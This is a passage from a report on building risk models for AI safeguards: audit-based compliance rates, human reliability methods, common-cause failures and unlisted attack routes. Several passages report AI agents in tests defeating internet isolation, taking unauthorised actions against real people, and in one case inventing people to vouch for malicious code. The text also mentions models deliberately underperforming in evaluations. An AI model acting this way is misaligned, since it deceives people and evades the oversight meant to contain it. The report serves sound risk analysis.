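| Meta's, run by Irregular | Isolation from the internet | Open by mistake | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's own | Isolation from the internet | In force, but agents defeated it | Late May to 20 July, with interruptions | "Millions" |
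| OpenAI's own | Production classifiers | Off on purpose | Throughout these tests | "Millions" |
| OpenAI's own | Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Not running on these tests | Throughout these tests | "Millions" |

OpenAI's "millions" refers to a search of past training and test runs for misbehaviour of any kind, so it can't be used as the denominator in calculating how often any of the three safeguards was not in force.

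### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) states that between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a hacking exercise took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

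The 8.2% estimates how often agents misbehave when safeguards are absent. It doesn't measure how often safeguards are absent by mistake, because AISI deliberately turned internet access on and the classifiers off, and all 122 runs followed the plan on those two settings. A risk model has to multiply the two rates. If isolation were missing by mistake in 1% of runs, and agents misbehaved in 8.2% of those, about one run in 1,200 would contain an unauthorised action for that reason.

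AISI's test provides no evidence of any outage. In the running example, a modeller who mistook 8.2% for the share of time the classifier is off would assume a month's outage every year and raise the estimate from 0.01 to about 0.026 harmful events.

The 8.2% misbehaviour rate is not stable either, because it depends on the mix of models. AISI tested seven. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and, by subtraction, for nine of the ten with misbehaviour, a rate of 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. A different mix could have produced almost any rate between zero and 21%. The runs also influenced each other, since one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

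AISI made one configuration error. In a number of runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. It also says it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. A compliance check would not have caught this, because staff were following an outdated plan.

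### From tests to customers

All these incidents happened in tests, while the running example is a model sold to the public. Mistakes are probably more dangerous in hacking tests, where the developer has already removed the classifiers and the exercise rewards persistence. Anthropic wrote that it had largely been relying on a single layer of defence. If the same models had run with a public product's safeguards, other layers would have remained. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

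It is unclear whether mistakes are also more frequent in tests. An outside firm may build a new environment for each exercise, which gives two organisations many chances to misunderstand each other. A public product changes less from day to day, but a faulty update could affect every customer at once. A modeller would need to know what share of customer traffic a required classifier failed to cover, and the incidents do not provide that figure.

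Some customers are exempt from certain safeguards by agreement. Anthropic gives a number of partners access to models with reduced cyber safeguards, for purposes such as defensive work. The plan allows these exemptions, so they aren't compliance failures, but an event tree that sends every attempt through the classifier leaves them out. Suppose 4 of the 200 attempts a year in the running example came through exempt accounts, with screening and monitoring working as usual. Those four would account for 0.004 harmful events a year, raising the total from 0.01 to nearly 0.014. The company could therefore report perfect compliance while understating its risk by more than a quarter.

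### Promises broken and promises withdrawn

Some safeguards are promises about what a company will do later. For example, Clymer and colleagues' safety case relies on the developer to restrict a dangerous model within a month. The record of other promises gives some indication of how reliable this one is.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent breach of voluntary commitments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the magazine that the developers concerned had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and made similar pledges in 2024 under a G7 code of conduct. Google's spokesperson did not make clear whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

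Several months later a group of British lawmakers wrote to Google about the delay. They asked the company to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable (Fortune, 2025). Whether a report is late depends on how deployment is defined. A developer that calls a public release a trial can say its report isn't due yet, even if critics who count from the first day of public use consider the promise broken.

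Cases like this can't be used to estimate a rate, because journalists write about the reports that fail to appear. Estimating one would require listing every release that a commitment covered and checking each against the same definition. That would still measure how often developers publish reports, not how often safeguards are in force. A developer may have run all its tests and written them up late, so a missing model card is weak evidence that a classifier is off, although it makes it harder for anyone outside the company to check.

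Companies can also withdraw a promise before they break it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge from its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A tally of broken commitments should leave this out, because Anthropic changed the rule rather than breaching it, but a risk model has to include it. An analyst who had counted on the pause to end a dangerous situation can no longer do so, even though the company has complied with its policy throughout. For any promised measure, the analyst needs to estimate both how likely the company is to retain the rule and how likely it is to follow the rule while it lasts.

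### Who checks

Anthropic and OpenAI did most of the investigation into their own incidents and set the terms for outside reviewers. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. According to Fortune (2026), it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in, but excludes both June, when staff let the test continue, and the alert on 19 July. The review could therefore show a good deal about how the agents behaved, but much less about whether people had responded properly.

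Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader because it lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The first term is eight weeks, and either side's consent is needed to extend it. Anthropic signed voluntarily, and another developer could decline to offer such an agreement.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. California's SB 53 is binding, but regulators still depend on what a developer knows and discloses. Before July, for example, Anthropic could not have reported an open connection that it didn't know about. Audits under Illinois's SB 315 start in 2028.

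An auditor can get both of the missing counts by picking runs at random and inspecting their settings. Confirming that a company has a written rule about isolation doesn't show how often the rule is followed.

Companies could collect those counts sooner. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation. If testers record the number of checks and how many found an open connection, whether or not a model would have used it, Anthropic will be able to calculate how often isolation is missing at the start of a test. It would still need monitoring during the run to count connections that someone opens after the test has started.

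## Estimating compliance failure and adding it to the model

A company can estimate its compliance failure rate $c$ if it records how many checks it made and how many found a safeguard off. Suppose the company in the running example audits its classifier 80 times in a year, each time at a random moment and for a random customer, and finds it off 4 times. The obvious estimate of $c$ is 4/80, or 5%. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only four lapses, and an equally careful year of audits could easily have found two or seven.

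### What 80 audits can show

If the true rate is $c$ and the audits are independent, the chance of finding exactly 4 lapses is proportional to $c^4(1-c)^{76}$. An analyst with no earlier evidence can start by treating every value of $c$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Multiplying the two and rescaling, so that the total probability is 1, gives a Beta distribution:

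$$p(c \mid 4 \text{ of } 80) = \frac{c^4(1-c)^{76}}{B(5,77)}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{4+1}{80+2} = 6.1\%$$

Here $B(5,77)$ is the rescaling constant. The mean is above 5% because the uniform prior has the same effect as two extra audits, one of which found a lapse. The analyst can be 95% sure that the rate lies between 2.0% and 12.2%.

Two imaginary audits make little difference when added to 80 real ones, but they matter when there are only a few real ones. After five audits with no lapses, the same formula gives $1/7$, or 14%, and nearly all of that comes from the prior.

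Suppose the company instead makes 300 audits and finds no lapses. The rate could still be above zero. To get an upper bound, the analyst looks for the value of $c$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-c)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad c = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean audits.

All of this depends on the audits being random and independent. If the company audited once a day for 80 days and found the classifier off on four consecutive days, it has seen one outage, not four. One outage in 80 days is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every nine years to one every two weeks. Audits that staff know about in advance are even less reliable, because someone can reconnect the classifier the evening before.

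### Lapses that audits miss

An auditor may look at a settings page that lists the classifier as active when it is receiving no traffic. If audits catch only 60% of the lapses in front of them, the company has to divide by 0.6, so the observed 5% becomes

$$c = \frac{0.05}{0.6} = 8.3\%$$

The bound from 300 clean audits rises in the same way, from 1% to about 1.7%. If auditors also raise false alarms in a share $f$ of the cases where the classifier is running, and catch a share $s$ of real lapses, the corrected rate is

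$$c = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

With $f$ at 1%, the 8.3% comes down to 6.8%.

The company can measure $s$ by switching the classifier off on some test accounts without telling the auditors. If the auditors found 12 of 20 planted lapses, that would give the 60%. But 20 is also a small sample, and the true figure could be roughly 40% to 80%, which puts $c$ between about 6% and 13%. Planted lapses are probably also easier to find than real ones, because the company can only plant kinds of fault it already knows about.

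Incident reports are cheaper than audits but more biased. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once studied whether analysts could calculate human error rates from the event reports that nuclear plants send it. These reports cover errors that somebody noticed and had to disclose. They don't record how many times staff did the same job correctly, so analysts have to find the denominator for the error rate elsewhere. An AI company's incident log has the same limitation, and it may also omit lapses that nobody exploited.

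### How long lapses last

A company that has no audits may still know when each lapse started and ended. The share of time that a safeguard is off, which engineers call its unavailability, is the number of lapses multiplied by their average length. Two lapses a year of ten days each give

$$c = \frac{2 \times 10}{365} = 5.5\%$$

If two lapses happened last year, the long-run average could be anywhere from one in four years to seven a year, and $c$ could be anywhere from 0.7% to 20%. The log omits any lapse that is still going on unnoticed, and the longest lapses are the most likely to be missed this way.

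When a lapse lasts until the next scheduled check, its average length is half the interval between checks, so checks every twenty days would produce lapses averaging ten days. If the company checked daily, two lapses a year would last about half a day each, and $c$ would fall from 5.5% to 0.3%, even though engineers made just as many mistakes.

Time is the right measure only when a lapse affects everyone. If each of the two outages affected a tenth of customers, the classifier would be missing from about 0.55% of traffic, and entering 5.5% would overstate the problem tenfold.

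### Putting the rate into the event tree

Let $q$ be the failure probability of a safeguard that is in force. It is in force for a share $1-c$ of attempts and fails to stop a share $q$ of those. For the rest it is off and stops nothing. The effective failure probability is therefore

$$q_{\text{eff}} = q(1-c) + c$$

For the classifier, $q$ is 0.05. With $c$ also at 0.05,

$$q_{\text{eff}} = 0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.0975$$

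and the estimate of harm almost doubles, from 0.01 to 0.0195 events a year. Since the formula is linear in $c$, an analyst who is unsure about $c$ can enter the mean of the Beta distribution and get the correct average. The 6.1% from the 80 audits gives 0.0216 harmful events a year, and the ends of its interval give 0.014 and 0.033.

The same compliance failure rate does much less damage to a weak safeguard.

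| Safeguard that is off 5% of the time | Failure probability in force | Effective failure probability | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.01 |
| Account screening | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.0105 |
| Monitoring | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Classifier | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0195 |
| All three, independently | – | – | 0.025 |

The last row assumes that lapses in different safeguards are independent, which is wrong if a single faulty update can disable several of them.

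Compliance matters more as classifiers improve. Suppose the company bought one that missed 0.001 of attempts. If both the old and new classifiers were always on, the switch would cut harm fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0002 events a year. If each were off 5% of the time, it would cut harm only from 0.0195 to 0.0102. Keeping the old classifier and ensuring it was always on would do slightly better, at 0.01. A safeguard's effective failure probability can't fall below $c$, however good the safeguard is.

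Some lapses are partial. If an update replaced the classifier with an old version that misses 30% of attempts, the analyst would multiply the second term by 0.3, and the effective failure probability would be 0.0625.

An analyst can also count the same lapses twice. A red team that attacks the live product at random times, without warning, will sometimes find the classifier off, so its results already include $c$. Adding the term again would overstate the risk. The same applies if an expert's estimate of $q$ already allows for lapses, as Expert E's did.

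### When attackers look for the gap

The formula assumes that an attempt is no more likely than other traffic to reach an unprotected system. That may be reasonable for brief outages at unpredictable times, but it is a poor assumption for a permanent gap, such as an old interface that never got the classifier. That interface might carry 5% of the company's traffic but a larger share of the attempts, because attackers will tell each other about it.

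If 30% of attempts go through that interface, and screening and monitoring still apply there, the classifier's effective failure probability is

$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.335$$

and harm rises to 0.067 events a year. This is more than three times the 0.0195 that the traffic share gives. If every attacker found the interface, harm would be 0.2 events a year, as if the company had no classifier at all. Two companies could both report truthfully that their classifiers cover 95% of traffic and differ tenfold in risk.

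Random outages give some protection against this, but less against patient attackers. If the classifier is off 5% of the time, an attacker who tries on twelve random occasions has a 46% chance of encountering at least one outage.

A company needs to estimate the share of dangerous attempts that go through without the classifier, rather than the share of all traffic that does. If it keeps logs, it can later run the classifier on the exchanges that went through without it and compare the number of dangerous ones with the number in ordinary traffic. This method counts only the attempts that the classifier would recognise, so it could miss a skilled attacker's disguised requests in both groups.

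A more ambitious approach is to model the attackers' choices. Paté-Cornell describes diagrams in which each side's decision depends on what it knows about the other's. In her cyberattack model, the attackers' choice of target depends partly on how hard the system is to penetrate and on the countermeasures in place. In such a model, closing one gap doesn't remove all of its risk, because some attackers will switch to the next easiest route. The analyst has to estimate what attackers know and want, which is harder than counting outages.

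### Human reliability analysis

New companies and new products have no audit history. The nuclear industry had a similar problem estimating how often operators would make mistakes in plants that had hardly ever had an accident. It used human reliability analysis, which estimates error rates from the details of the work. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, trace the method to studies of aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s. They describe three phases, in which the analyst identifies possible errors, adds them to the risk model and gives each one a probability.

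*Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, from Sandia National Laboratories, sets out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst first lists each step of a worker's task, along with the cue for starting it and the feedback that confirms it worked. For each possible error, the analyst estimates how likely it is, how likely it is to go uncorrected, and what happens if it does. A draft of the handbook from the NRC also shows how to estimate equipment unavailability from these probabilities, which is the quantity an AI company needs for its classifier.

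Typical error probabilities run from about 0.001 to 0.1. A worker who follows a clear written procedure and ticks off each step will overlook a given step about once in 1,000 times. The rate rises to about once in 100 when the worker doesn't tick off steps and the steps look alike, and it can reach once in 10 for an instruction buried in a paragraph. SPAR-H, a simpler method, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies by factors for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the procedures. High stress doubles the probability and poor procedures multiply it by five, so the probability for an action rises from 0.001 to 0.01 when both apply.

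Suppose engineers update the system 100 times a year, have to reconnect the classifier by hand each time, and forget with probability 0.003. That makes 0.3 lapses a year. If each lasts ten days, the classifier is off for three days in an average year, or 0.8% of the time. According to the draft handbook, replacing procedures written as continuous text with well-designed procedures and checklists would reduce errors by a factor of 3 to 10. That would lower $c$ to between 0.08% and 0.27%. The factors are the handbook's rough estimates, not measurements.

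The company might also have a second engineer check the first one's work. If the second engineer alone would miss 10% of errors, it is tempting to divide the error rate by ten. THERP has a correction for people who influence each other. At its "high dependence" level, the second person's chance of missing the error is

$$\frac{1 + 0.1}{2} = 0.55$$

so the check removes less than half of the errors. A colleague who trusts the first engineer and glances at the same screen may well be no better than that.

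Analysts can learn a good deal by asking people to talk through their work. The draft handbook quotes an informal test from the Reactor Safety Study, in which operators could explain generally what they would do in an emergency but were not always sure where the switches were. The study's analysts therefore gave them relatively high error rates for the early stages of a major accident. A developer that has promised to withdraw a dangerous model within a month could ask the people responsible to explain, step by step, how they would do it.

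A classifier left off by mistake is what Kelly and Boring call a latent error, one that sits unnoticed in a system long before an accident begins. They conclude that latent errors contribute to accidents at least as much as the active errors that set an accident off. Their tally of 37 events at nuclear plants includes 15 failures to correct a known deficiency. Another table covers the reports of 40 inspection teams, which found problems with procedures in 65% of reports and with management and organisation in 83%.

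Later methods cover a wider range of errors. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA divides a human action into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, doing it, and coordinating between teams. The open connection in Anthropic's tests, which came from a misunderstanding between two firms, would fall under coordination.

### From a manager's deadline to a lapse

An engineer may forget a step or skip it to meet a deadline. The classifier ends up in the same state either way, but a checklist is much less useful for preventing deliberate skipping. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) extended the risk model to cover the reasons for such behaviour. SAM stands for System, Action, Management. The analyst starts with an ordinary risk model of the system, adds the decisions and actions of people who affect its parts, and then adds the management decisions that affect those people,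 such as incentives, training and procedures.

The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates this with a ship that loses propulsion and may run aground and spill oil. The first level covers the probabilities that the crew can control the drift, that the ship grounds and that the tank breaks. At the second level, poor maintenance makes a loss of propulsion more likely, and an unskilled crew makes grounding more likely. The third level includes the budget and time allowed for maintenance, and how the company hires and trains its crews.

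For the running example, suppose the company updates its system 50 times a year and one update in five disconnects the classifier. A final check catches this whenever someone does it. Engineers skip the check after 2% of updates on a normal schedule and after 20% when a product launch is close. A missed fault lasts ten days.

| | Normal schedule | Launch schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses a year | 50 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 |
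| Share of time the classifier is off | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| Harmful events a year | 0.011 | 0.020 |

A company that worked to a launch schedule all year would average about 0.009 more harmful events a year than one that never did. At the earlier average of \$100 million in damage per event, that is roughly \$0.9 million a year. A manager can compare this figure with the cost of slower launches, but not if the model contains only a classifier with a failure probability of 0.05.

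To estimate how often people skip a step, such as a check on an update, Murphy and Paté-Cornell use three alternative models of how someone forms an intention. In a rational model, the engineer compares the time saved with the likely consequences of getting caught or causing harm. In a bounded rationality model, the engineer has limited time and attention and might stop at the first plan that seems good enough. In a rule-based model, the engineer follows a habit, perhaps that a minor update doesn't need the check. A separate model covers whether people manage to do what they intend. This distinction matters to a manager because a penalty for skipping the check might influence an engineer who weighs the consequences but have no effect on one who forgets.

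The numbers linking management to behaviour are the method's weak point. Murphy and Paté-Cornell demonstrated the method on an invented case about transporting hazardous materials. Paté-Cornell and Murphy also drew on studies of real cases involving the Piper Alpha oil platform, the space shuttle's heat shield and patients under anaesthesia. Even after a real accident, it is hard to know how often workers under less pressure would have made the same mistake.

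The National Academies reject the common "80–20 rule", a shortcut that attributes 80% of risk to human error. The share varies between systems, and an analyst who traces causes back far enough can blame almost any failure on somebody's decision. Adding a fixed share for human error can also count an error twice, once as a mistake and once as the technical failure it led to. A standard human-error factor for every AI safeguard would have the same faults.

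### What carries over to AI developers

The calculation of unavailability and the advice about checklists and independent checks carry over well to AI deployment, because reconnecting a classifier after an update is much the same kind of task as reopening a valve after maintenance.

The error probabilities themselves are harder to apply to AI companies. They describe trained workers doing defined tasks on equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI company may rebuild its systems several times a year. They also mostly cover people who are trying to follow the procedure. In one comparison by the NRC, nuclear operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks in requalification exams, or 1.1%. People taking an exam have a strong reason to do each step properly, so a figure like this includes few of the shortcuts they might take on an ordinary working day.

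Above all, an error probability doesn't cover a deliberate decision by the company. One of the definitions of human error that Kelly and Boring list includes intentional circumvention, so researchers have not ignored the subject. But an analyst can't use a table of slip probabilities to estimate how likely executives are to suspend a classifier because a competitor has released a product without one and customers are leaving.

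Other industries face commercial pressure too. Paté-Cornell uses Piper Alpha as an example of cutting corners on an offshore platform, and she writes that the crew had ignored several near misses before BP's 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. SAM's rational model can readily include such pressure, but evidence for it is hard to find in AI because there have been few companies, few releases and many policy changes.

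Suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that the company suspends its classifier for three months to keep up with a rival. On average the classifier would be off 2.5% of the time, which raises expected harmful events from 0.01 to about 0.015 a year. That average combines nine years in ten at 0.01 with one at 0.0575. If attackers heard of the suspension and doubled their attempts while it lasted, the figure for that year would rise to 0.1075.

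Random audits are a poor way to estimate the chance that a company will decide to set aside a safeguard. If the company had little reason to do so during the year audited, even a hundred audits won't show how it would act under pressure. Audits also don't record a failure when the company withdraws the rule itself, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The analyst has to estimate the chance separately, from the company's past decisions, its finances, and whether a regulator or contract would stop it, and the estimate will be mostly judgement.

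### Compliance in current AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for AI risk models. As they summarize them, neither has a separate term for a required safeguard that is not in force. The first breaks risk into the frequency of attacks, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage done. An analyst could include lapses in the chance of success, but would have to think of doing so. The second is the Bayesian network for cyberattacks, whose probability of "proper application" comes close to $1-c$. Adding an "in force" node for each defensive control would supply the missing term.

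Jackson and colleagues write that most current models show an attack against "an assumed defender posture". A model with a fixed posture can't represent a defence that is missing on some days. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for advanced AI "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

Even a model that included a term for compliance failure would lack the data to estimate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

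An analyst without good data can still calculate bounds. The draft THERP handbook recommends running a model once with consistently low error probabilities and once with consistently high ones. For the company that found 4 lapses in 80 audits, the low run could use a lapse rate of 2.0% and assume that auditors miss nothing. The high run could use 12.2% and assume that auditors catch only 60% of lapses, which raises the rate to 20%. The two runs give 0.014 and 0.049 harmful events a year, still without allowing for attackers who look for the gap.

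The company can also work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. If its limit were 0.02 harmful events a year, the classifier's effective failure probability could be at most 0.1, and

$$c \le \frac{0.1 - 0.05}{0.95} = 5.3\%$$

It would need 56 random audits that find no lapses to be 95% confident of meeting that limit, or 94 if its auditors catch only 60% of lapses.

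## Shared causes and unknown ways to fail

Suppose each of the three safeguards in the running example is off 5% of the time. If they lapse independently, the company can expect 0.025 harmful events a year. If one faulty update switches off all three together for that 5% of the time, an attacker who arrives during the lapse faces no safeguards, and the estimate rises to 0.11. An auditor who checked any single safeguard would find the same 5% in either case.

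Many risk models leave out shared causes like this update, as well as routes to the harm that the modeller didn't think of. Both omissions usually make the estimate too low, and the proportional error is larger when the safeguards look stronger on paper.

### One cause, several failures

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several safeguards fail at once. Nuclear plants have duplicate pumps and generators so that one can fail without causing an accident. Risk studies have found that shared causes are the main reason duplicates become unavailable together. For example, two pumps may have the same design flaw, or one technician may have serviced both incorrectly. Analysts look for such links by asking whether components share a design, an installer, a maintenance routine or an environment.

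In the running example, the classifier and the monitoring software might run on the same servers, read their settings from the same file or depend on the same administrator account. Suppose that in 1% of attempts one such cause has disabled all three safeguards. The chance that an attempt gets past them is then

$$0.99 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01495$$

and the estimate of harm rises from 0.01 to about 0.03 events a year. Two-thirds of that harm comes from the 1% of attempts that meet no safeguards. If the cause disabled only the classifier and monitoring, account screening would still stop half of those attempts, and the estimate would be 0.02.

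If the company's tests sometimes hit such an outage, the 0.5, 0.05 and 0.2 already include the 1%. The analyst then has to remove that 1% from each figure before multiplying, which gives 0.028 instead of 0.03.

The simplest model of shared causes in engineering is the beta-factor model. Let $Q$ be the total failure probability of one component and $\beta$ the share of its failures that come from a shared cause. For $n$ identical components,

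$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^n$$

The beta factor model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software.

Suppose the company adds more classifiers of the same kind. Each misses 5% of attempts, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, such as a disguise absent from all the training data.

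| Number of classifiers | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with $\beta = 0.1$ | Harmful events a year, with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0051 | 0.0010 |

If the classifiers fail independently, each extra one cuts the miss rate by a factor of 20. With the shared cause, the second classifier cuts it by a factor of seven and the third by about a quarter, and no number of classifiers can bring it below 0.005. After the second classifier, the company would do better to buy a safeguard that works in a different way.

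Nuclear analysts can estimate $\beta$ from industry-wide records of past failures and combine it with the failure rate at their own plant. AI developers have no comparable records, so the 0.1 is a guess. Even a well-measured $\beta$ doesn't identify what causes the shared failures, so an analyst can't tell from it whether separate administrator accounts would prevent most of them or none.

The all-or-nothing assumption is also crude when a group has three or more components, since a real cause may disable only two of them. Some newer models use separate rates for events that disable one, two or three components. A review for Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, recommends one of these, the General Multiple Failure Rate Model.

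Analysts can overstate shared causes too. The NRC warns that uncertainty in this kind of modelling can lead to overestimates that affect decisions, and it has looked for better guidance on which components belong in the same group. If an outside supplier screened the company's accounts on the supplier's own systems, an analyst who put screening in the group would report 0.03 harmful events a year instead of the correct 0.02.

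### One uncertain number used several times

Two safeguards can also be linked because the analyst is unsure about the same thing in both. Suppose the company runs two identical classifiers and doesn't know how good the design is. Each misses either 1% or 9% of attempts, with equal probability, so the average is 5%. Even if the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that both miss an attempt is

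$$\frac{0.01^2 + 0.09^2}{2} = 0.0041$$

and not $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. In general, for an uncertain failure probability $q$,

$$E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \text{Var}(q)$$

Whenever the analyst is uncertain, the variance is positive and squaring the average gives too low an answer. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this error in 1981. An analyst makes it in a simulation by drawing a separate random value for each of two identical components, as if one copy of a design could be good and the other bad.

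The safeguards in the running example are all different, but their failure probabilities may all be wrong for the same reason: real attackers could be more or less skilled than the people who tested the safeguards. If this makes all three probabilities either half the stated figures or one and a half times as large, with equal probability, the estimate is either 0.00125 or 0.034 harmful events a year, with an average of 0.0175. If the three errors were independent, the average would be 0.01.

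The Monte Carlo example shows a larger effect. When its three uncertain inputs varied independently, the mean was about 0.02 harmful events a year. If they rose and fell in perfect step, the mean would be 0.074, although the median would still be 0.01. A company that published the median would then be reporting about a seventh of the harm it should expect. (Errors that tended to offset each other would lower the mean, for instance if the company strengthened monitoring whenever it relaxed screening.)

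### Capabilities that rise together

In AI risk assessment, estimation errors are more likely to reinforce each other than to cancel. Jackson and colleagues point out that capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for hiding it from detection, so an analyst who underestimates one step of an attack will probably underestimate the next. This is their main example of why the usual assumption of independence is rarely justified.

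But they also see a limit to how much dropping the assumption helps. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs, and someone has to estimate how strongly the parameters in each pair are linked. In some cases, the estimate may be too uncertain to be worth including. They take this as a reason to use fewer parameters.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) account for some of these links in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In their method, developed at the non-profit SaferAI, experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. If several steps share a known cause, such as the attacker's skill, the modeller can add a node for it that points to all of them. For links without a known cause, the modeller can use a copula, a function that links variables without changing their individual distributions. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of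 their cyberattack example for simplicity.

The simulation does allow for differences in outlook between experts, because each run takes every value from the same expert. Suppose one expert puts the failure probabilities of the classifier and monitoring at 0.02 and 0.1, and another puts them at 0.08 and 0.3. If the analyst averages the figures for each safeguard first, they come to 0.05 and 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.01 harmful events a year. If the analyst instead works through the whole tree with each expert's values and then averages the results, the estimate is 0.013, because the pessimistic expert's two high figures are multiplied together.

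Murray and colleagues list other links that they leave out, such as the one between attackers' chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect more people to try when success is more likely. Suppose the AI model's help is equally likely to be weak, with 100 attempts a year and a 0.005 chance that an assisted attempt causes harm, or strong, with 300 attempts and a 0.015 chance. The averages are still 200 attempts and a 0.01 chance. But the average harm without safeguards is 2.5 events a year, while multiplying the averages gives only 2.

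Murray and colleagues worry most about one shared cause, under-elicitation, in which testers fail to find out what an AI model can do. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately performed badly. Every risk model that uses the test results would then underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues call under-elicitation a "massive common cause of underestimation" and expect it to matter more than any other parameter.

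Suppose a company has five risk models for five kinds of harm, each estimating 0.01 events a year, and each estimate has a 20% chance of being five times too low because of poor testing. The expected total is 0.09 events a year whether or not the errors are linked, because the analyst adds the estimates rather than multiplying them. But the chance that all five estimates are too low rises from about 1 in 3,000 if the errors are independent to 1 in 5 if they share a single cause. When all five are too low, the company faces 0.25 harmful events a year instead of the 0.05 it planned for.

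### Routes that nobody listed

An attacker might steal a copy of the AI model, bribe an employee, or find a way in that no one at the company has imagined. The event tree has no branch for any of these. A leak term is a probability that the analyst adds for routes to the outcome that the model doesn't list. For an OR gate with listed causes $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a leak $\ell$,

$$P(\text{outcome}) = 1 - (1-\ell)(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

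In the running example, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards by the listed route. If unlisted routes add another 0.5%, the total chance becomes $1 - 0.995 \times 0.995 \approx 0.01$, and the estimate of harm doubles to 0.02 events a year.

Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero "for the sake of simplicity", though they acknowledge that it matters and don't claim to have listed every path. They also set it to zero for AND gates, where it would account for attackers who succeed without completing a step the model treats as necessary.

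A leak also limits how much the company gains from better safeguards. The table shows the running example with the existing classifier and with one that misses a tenth as many attempts.

| Leak past the safeguards | Harmful events a year, existing classifier | Harmful events a year, better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.05% | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

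The better classifier prevents about 0.009 harmful events a year in every row, so an analyst can recommend buying it without knowing the size of the leak. The analyst does need to know that size to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the final column varies a hundredfold.

A risk assessment can miss whole scenarios as well as routes past a safeguard. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues suggest lists of attackers, targets and attack types that give 560 possible combinations. They select a small number, partly by asking which have been common in the past. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent that spreads an AI worm through self-driving cars. They defend the choice on the grounds that they forecast only twelve months ahead and expect new kinds of attack to make up a small part of the risk in that time. A company that wanted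 to use the same model for several years couldn't rely on that defence.

Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues regarded many current estimates as lower bounds because the estimates leave out some scenarios. Nobody has an objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even for cyberattacks, and it is even harder to assess for loss of control. One research priority from the workshop is to find a way to tell whether a model's output is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.

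An incomplete estimate is sure to be a lower bound only if the figures for the listed scenarios aren't too high. Suppose the company's best estimate for the listed scenarios is 0.01 harmful events a year, but it triples three inputs to be cautious and reports 0.27. The reported figure is a lower bound only if the unlisted scenarios add at least 0.26. When a model has both cautious inputs and missing scenarios, the analyst can't tell whether the total is too high or too low.

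Splitting a step into smaller ones can make a risk model's omissions worse. Murray and colleagues note that an expert judging whether a state's hackers will get into a network draws on a general sense of how often they succeed. If the modeller breaks that step into specific methods, the model will miss some that the expert's overall judgement had covered.

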